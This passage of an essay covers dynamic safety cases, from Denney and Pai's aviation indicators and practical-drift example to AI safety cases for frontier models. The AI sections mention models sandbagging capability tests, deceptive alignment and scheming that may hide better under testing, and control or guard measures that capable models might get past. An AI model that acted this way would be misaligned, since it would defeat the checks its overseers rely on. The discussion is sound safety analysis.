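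The partners built the measure into the aircraft's software, which translated it into commands to continue, slow down or stop. The same paper proposed that the numbers machines act on can change during a mission, but that it makes more sense to revise the argument between missions, because the argument is meant to convince people. Denney and Pai kept this division.

Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, called these the inner and outer loops and gave their goal as "insight, not numbers". They also tried colouring the argument's boxes according to live data. A claim turns green only if everything beneath it is green. Under the strict version of the rule, one red box turns its parent red, so a failed branch is no longer averaged out. Under a permissive version, a red box turns its parent red only if none of the parent's other supports is green.

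### Turning a safety target into an indicator

A red box shows which claim has failed, but not how much more dangerous the operation has become. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) tried to measure this increase in danger by connecting operating data to the safety architecture, a model of how hazards arise and which barriers guard against them.

In their taxiing example, the aircraft moves at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility. Either a controller fault or obscured centreline markings can make it stray too far from the centreline, and it can then run off the side. Four barriers guard against straying, including a "perception failover" that disconnects the neural network when it can't be trusted. Emergency braking guards against running off the runway.

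A safety indicator needs a metric, a threshold and an exposure. If the target is at most one runway excursion per million taxi operations, the metric is the number of excursions, the threshold is one and the exposure is 1,000,000 operations. Denney and Pai then suppose that 10 per cent of operations take place in the wet, dusky setting, and cut the exposure for that setting to 100,000 operations.

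This allocation uses up the whole target. Out of a million operations, 100,000 happen in that setting, and the indicator allows one excursion among them. The other 900,000 operations can't have any. In symbols, if r₁ is the excursion rate in the wet setting and r₂ the rate everywhere else, the target requires

0.1 × r₁ + 0.9 × r₂ ≤ 1/1,000,000.

If r₁ is 1 in 100,000, the first term equals the entire right-hand side, so r₂ must be zero. Giving the wet setting half the target instead would allow one excursion in 200,000 operations there and one in 1.8 million in the other settings. Denney and Pai say that a target must first be divided among settings, and they leave the combined calculation to future work. But anyone who copied the example for each setting would approve far more risk than the target permits.

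Counting excursions is also a slow way to detect a problem. If the true rate in the wet setting were three times the limit, there would still be about a 20 per cent chance of no more than one excursion in 100,000 operations. Barriers fail more often than aircraft leave runways, so counting barrier failures gives earlier warning. For the perception failover, Denney and Pai set a limit of two failures in ten operations. That limit is too easy to exceed, because a failover that worked 75 per cent of the time, as it had in testing, would exceed it in nearly half of all runs of ten.

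### How the method exposes practical drift

The main method uses those ten operations to revise an estimate of the barrier's reliability instead of passing or failing it. If a barrier worked in s of t tests before deployment, and then in y of n real operations, the new estimate is (s + y)/(t + n). This is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve over all possible reliabilities that narrows as the data accumulate. Denney and Pai revise the probabilities of the initiating events in the same way, then use the new figures in the safety architecture to calculate a new probability of harm.

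They apply this to practical drift, in which people loosen safety measures a little at a time to get more out of a system. Because nothing bad happens, nobody notices that the risk has gone up. They compare it to driving above the speed limit because the rest of the traffic does.

Suppose an airport wants aircraft off the runway sooner, so the operator lets the neural network steer further off course before disconnecting it. The failover may work perfectly by the new rule. Denney and Pai insist that the metric must keep counting failures by the original rule, because that is the one the safety case assumed. By that standard it fails four times in ten operations:

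| Quantity | Before deployment | After ten operations |
|---|---|---|
| Failover works when needed | 24 of 32, or 0.75 | 30 of 42, or 0.714 |
| Markings are obscured | 10 of 200, or 0.05 | 14 of 210, or 0.067 |
| Excursion, per operation in this setting | 1.60 in 100,000 | 2.39 in 100,000 |

The risk is still in the category "low", and no aircraft has left the runway. But the risk ratio, the new probability divided by the approved one, is 1.49. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level and no longer meets the safety target. There may still have been no accident. Plotted over time, these ratios would show the drift as a rising line.

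The example's numbers are illustrative, and they aren't entirely consistent. The approved risk of 1.6 in 100,000 is already above the indicator's limit of 1 in 100,000 for the same setting. The example also counts the six operations without a failure both as successes for the failover and as times when the markings were visible, but the failover only has to act when they aren't visible. If the failover acted only four times and failed each time, its estimated reliability is 24 out of 36, or 0.67. The method would still detect the drift, but its estimate depends on knowing how often a barrier had to work, which operators may not record.

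Denney and colleagues had suggested rules for responding to a higher risk figure the year before. If the risk has risen but remains below the target, the operator can improve the barriers or accept the increase. If the risk exceeds the target, operation should stop.

### What AdvoCATE automates

AdvoCATE, Denney and Pai's safety case software, keeps hazards, requirements, arguments, evidence and the safety architecture in one linked model. Denney and Pai (2015) describe how it fills in reusable argument patterns from data, so an engineer with a table of hazards doesn't have to draw the same branch for each one. *Automated Assurance Cases* describes how it can also trace what a change affects and create tasks for engineers. The 2024 prototype also imports live data, recalculates the indicators and shows in green or red whether each has met its threshold.

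Denney told NASA in 2020 that the tool was "a good test bed for our ideas", and that companies working on aerospace, self-driving cars, medical devices and cybersecurity had asked for it. These requests are evidence of interest, but not that a regulator ever approved anything because of the tool. Denney and Pai's lack of experience as evaluators matters especially for the dynamic features. A coloured table shows an engineer running a system whether an indicator is red, but it is little help to an evaluator, who has to ask whether the threshold was right and whether the indicator measures the right thing.

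Work on the idea has continued at Ames and elsewhere. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024) proposed connecting the assurance case to the software that controllers already use to monitor remote vehicles. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) takes up two of the four steps from 2015, identifying uncertainty and analysing operating data.

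Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. This could help with a weakness of AdvoCATE's 2024 prototype, which passes only averages through the safety architecture. A barrier that worked in 6 of 8 tests and one that worked in 600 of 800 both score 0.75, although the second figure deserves far more trust. Subjective logic would assign more uncertainty to the first barrier. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) passes these three-part opinions up through an argument and finds, in a worked example, that weakening one assumption lowers confidence in the top claim, as it should. But Graydon and Holloway had already found a counterexample to an older method that used three-part opinions, and had asked for more than worked examples.

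## What AI safety cases have taken from this work

In 2024 the idea of writing a safety case before releasing a powerful AI model moved from proposal to company policy. Joshua Clymer and three co-authors set it out in March. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), made it a research programme the same year. In October, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) described what a safety case might contain for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. According to Feakins and colleagues, two international documents on AI risk, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, use the Clymer and Buhl papers to define safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing risks from their models.

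### The inability argument

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. These closely match the parts of a GSN diagram, with the objective as the top goal and the scope as context. Their example is an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below one in ten million.

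No test could confirm a figure that small. The example therefore uses an inability argument, which holds that the model couldn't cause such harm even if it tried:

1. The developer identifies ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe.
2. Experts help to set red lines, which are levels of dangerous capability that the model must not reach.
3. The developer and outside testers check that the model stays below each line.
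4. The developer allows a margin, because people will get more out of the model after its release. The margin covers a year of better prompting and better supporting software, plus some further training. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

The experts may overlook a route to harm, and a model may deliberately do badly on the tests. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their example is sound. They also expect inability arguments to stop working once models plainly have the capabilities in question. A developer would then have to argue that safeguards would contain the model, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. These alternatives come from Clymer and colleagues, and in 2024 there was no well-established way to support any of them.

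The safety case also has to change after release. If it assumes that the model refuses harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should track the actual rate. A new jailbreak (a trick for getting around the refusals) or a major upgrade should trigger a revision. Denney's work on dynamic safety cases similarly connects assumptions to measurements and to triggers for revision.

### What the citations show

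The advice on updating probably didn't come from Denney directly. Buhl and colleagues credit it to a 2017 handbook chapter by Tim Kelly and a 2022 book by Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars. They list when and how to update a safety case after deployment as a question for future research, and don't cite the paper on dynamic safety cases in which Denney, Habli and Pai had proposed an answer nine years earlier, in 2015.

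Their reference list does include Denney, but most of what they borrow comes from older British sources:

| Origin | Works cited | What the citation supports |
|---|---|---|
| Denney, Pai and Habli | The 2011 paper on measuring confidence | One of four examples, in a footnote, of ways to model uncertainty |
| ASSURE | Langari and Maibaum's 2013 review of safety cases | The criticism that safety cases can give false assurance |
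| York | Kelly's chapter; the 2021 review by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins | What a safety case contains; how little evidence there is that safety cases work |
| Adelard | Its safety case manual; Bloomfield and Bishop's 2010 paper | Terminology; another of the four examples in the footnote |
| British defence | The 2007 edition of Def Stan 00-56; the Nimrod Review | The definition of a safety case; the need for capable reviewers |

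Buhl and colleagues cite the 2011 work directly but neither describe the method nor use it. Habli appears more often than Denney or Pai, as a co-author of four works on the list, two of them with Kelly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) turns the inability argument into a reusable pattern for cyberattacks, and also cites Habli and a standard account of GSN.

AI safety cases and Denney's methods both grew out of the York notation and British defence practice, so an AI safety case can look much like one of Denney's even if nobody who worked on it has read him. No public statement by Denney about frontier AI has come to light, including on whether his methods suit it.

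### Safe by design or safe because the tests found nothing

A more substantial citation comes from a 2026 paper by Habli and two York colleagues, Shaun Feakins and the legal scholar Phillip Morgan. Clymer and colleagues had suggested that arguments in AI safety cases could become fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases are dynamic documents, and cite the 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli in support. This documents a link between Denney's work and the debate about AI, but a limited one, because Habli co-wrote both papers. The 2026 paper doesn't take up the four-step cycle that made the 2015 proposal distinctive.

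Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. A developer trains a model, tests it and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing alarming. In aerospace, they argue, an engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and testing it by firing birds at it is only one step in the safety argument. An AI developer could likewise change the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or decide against a design whose reasoning would be hard to follow. A safety case that covers only the release omits those decisions.

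This criticism applies more to Clymer and colleagues, who said they were focusing on deployment decisions, than to Buhl and colleagues, who advise developers to sketch the argument while planning a training run and use that argument to choose safeguards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but think it is too brief.

They also question which hazards count. Clymer and colleagues had limited their framework to catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether training a model towards a subtly wrong goal creates a hazard only when someone can foresee enough deaths, and who would decide. Safety engineers normally record a hazard first and then assess how likely and how severe the harm would be.

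They also find a fault in the cyberattack template, which places evidence directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. As with the infusion pump's battery tests, somebody has to explain why the evidence supports the claim.

Feakins and colleagues then draw their own argument in GSN. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath it they place two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The other is the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument for each event covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence under every goal.

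For weapons, they show how the reasoning behind such an argument might go:

1. The model can help because its training data include relevant science. The data are too vast for the developer to remove the hazard completely.
2. The developer trains the model on human ratings of its answers, which makes it less likely to comply with harmful requests. This training is imperfect.
3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
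4. The risk owner, the person answerable for the decision, accepts the remaining risk or demands more work.

A reviewer could see from this which dangers the developer tried to eliminate and which it only reduced. But the example includes no estimate of how much weapons risk remains. The risk the owner accepts at the end is that the model becomes more flattering, a side effect of training on human ratings. The diagram is only an illustration, and it covers two hazards out of many, which is too few to support a goal about catastrophe in general.

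Deceptive alignment is harder still. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used deliberative alignment to cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A deceptive model may behave well because it is being tested, so the lower rate could partly reflect better concealment and is weaker evidence than a similar reduction would be for most machines. Starting the safety case earlier gives the developer more evidence, but it doesn't remove this problem.

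### Assuring the system around the model

York's broader proposal is *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli and six co-authors, including Richard Hawkins, who helped organise ASSURE in 2018. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, connects the technical case to its social setting, and keeps to established safety practice. It covers the whole system in which an AI model operates, whether the model does one narrow job or is a frontier model. The system matters because the same model may draft an email or help diagnose a patient, and automating tasks like diagnosis has so far relied on human oversight to catch mistakes.

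A hospital that builds a product on somebody else's model usually can't inspect how the developer trained it. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) extends the BIG argument to organisations in that position, which have to consider both the developer's choices and their own. The same three researchers also had a short talk on context, "LLMs and Context Fallacies", in the programme of ASSURE's *10th International Workshop on Assurance for Software-intensive Systems* (2025).

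Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who gave the talk before theirs, have gone furthest in moving attention from the model to the system. At the previous year's workshop, *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) had argued that nobody can give strong assurance for a large neural network, because its workings are opaque and tests cover only a tiny part of what it might encounter. Bloomfield and Rushby recommended that engineers treat the network as untrustworthy and put guards around it.

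They illustrate this with a self-driving car that sees an object on the road. The main system takes it for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An emergency brake, built from radar and simple physics, stops the car hard when the object gets close, without trying to identify it. Engineers can assure the brake by conventional methods. A third system, trained separately from the first, might notice an unidentified obstruction sooner and change lanes, so that the brake rarely has to act.

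Language models are harder to guard. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that language models lack an explicit model of the world and will therefore fail unpredictably. If a language model writes a program, conventional software can sometimes prove the program correct. Conventional software can't check a letter or a piece of research this way, so the guard may itself have to be an AI system. The method is therefore weakest for general-purpose assistants, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

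Other papers at ASSURE's *9th International Workshop on Assurance for Software-intensive Systems* (2024) addressed more specific problems. Tomas Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues discussed assurance cases for language models' resistance to attack and compliance with regulations. A group led from Toronto looked at using language models to identify what a change to a system affects, which AdvoCATE also automates.

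Bloomfield and Rushby sharpened their position in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), where they call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and urge engineers to build systems that "Use AI Safely". They want regulators to require outside monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses. They also describe the focus on existential risk as a distraction, partly because they thought that human-level AI was remote. AI has advanced so much since then that this forecast now looks like the weakest part of the paper. The case for monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms doesn't depend on the forecast. More capable models could do more damage if these safeguards failed, and would also be better at getting past them.

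### How developers and AISI use safety cases

Bloomfield and Rushby also presented *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) to people working on frontier AI, at AISI's November 2024 conference on safety frameworks in Berkeley. The paper covers how engineers assess critical systems such as flight controls, and how that experience could help AI developers. This is a firmer link between assurance engineering and AI policy than a shared vocabulary, but the link is through Adelard and SRI International, Rushby's employer, rather than through Denney.

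AISI's researchers have since helped write several outline safety cases. One is an argument that controls would contain a model even if it tried to cause harm, and another relies on AI systems debating each other. These outlines show how an argument might go, but no one released a particular model on the basis of them. Feakins and colleagues found that none of the work they surveyed on AI safety cases had been formally peer reviewed, which they attributed to the speed of the field.

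Google DeepMind went further in 2025 with a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried using it as a component in a customer's safety case. The fictional customer, RobotCorp, makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write their code. RobotCorp has to consider what happens if the agent is scheming, including how quickly it could respond after detecting a problem and what to do about code in robots it has already sold.

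Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers like RobotCorp would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that frontier developers do not currently make such cases available. In other industries, a component's maker can give the buyer its evidence to build on. Without that evidence, RobotCorp has to guard against a component it knows little about.

Barrett and colleagues' larger concern is that a safety case may no longer prove that anybody understands the system. Writing one used to force people to think, but developers are now in a hurry and AI can produce a coherent document for them. The group proposes that the decision maker should also write a short assurance case about their own understanding. The decision maker would have to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They would also have to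 record what they don't understand. The group designed tests for these abilities but has not yet tried them on real decision makers.

*Understanding* (2026), an earlier paper on the same theme, cites Bloomfield and Rushby's talk at ASSURE 2024. So at least one ASSURE paper has contributed to a line of work that now involves AI safety researchers. However, Assurance 2.0, the method behind that work, developed outside the workshop.

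### Whether safety cases are worth writing

Much of the argument for AI safety cases rests on their record in other fields, which the 2021 review by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, subtitled "An Impending Crisis?", had found poorly documented. Buhl and colleagues concede this, but reply that such evidence is hard to get, that most practitioners consider safety cases effective and that Britain recognises them as best practice. For the practitioners' opinion they cite a NASA report co-written by John Knight, one of ASSURE's first chairs. Practitioners' confidence is some evidence that safety cases work, but it can be misplaced, as it was among the people responsible for the Nimrod.

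Feakins and colleagues argue that the success of safety cases in other industries is a reason to use them for AI only if AI developers adopt those industries' techniques. That is a good criticism of careless borrowing, but the same doubt weakens their position, because copying the techniques faithfully would not show that they had made aircraft or reactors safer. Habli's own review is the best source for that doubt.

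Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a different objection. In a 2025 essay, *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt argues that companies should report the evidence they have about danger, because researchers who set out to write a safety case will look for reasons why the model is safe. Haddon-Cave found much the same with the Nimrod. Greenblatt also doubts that companies can make a strong case for very capable models that arrive soon, since that would require far better security and protection against scheming.

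Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, which developers collect from the start. On this view, Greenblatt has described a badly made safety case, of the kind safety engineers have complained about for years. The reply deals with the bias better than it deals with what happens when a company can't make its case. Buhl and colleagues would have the company hold back the model. Greenblatt thinks companies are unlikely to slow down on their own, and if that is right, a frank account of the danger would be more useful to governments than an unfinished argument for safety. Clymer, whose paper helped to start the field, also favours risk reports for now, because they take less work and are more politically feasible.
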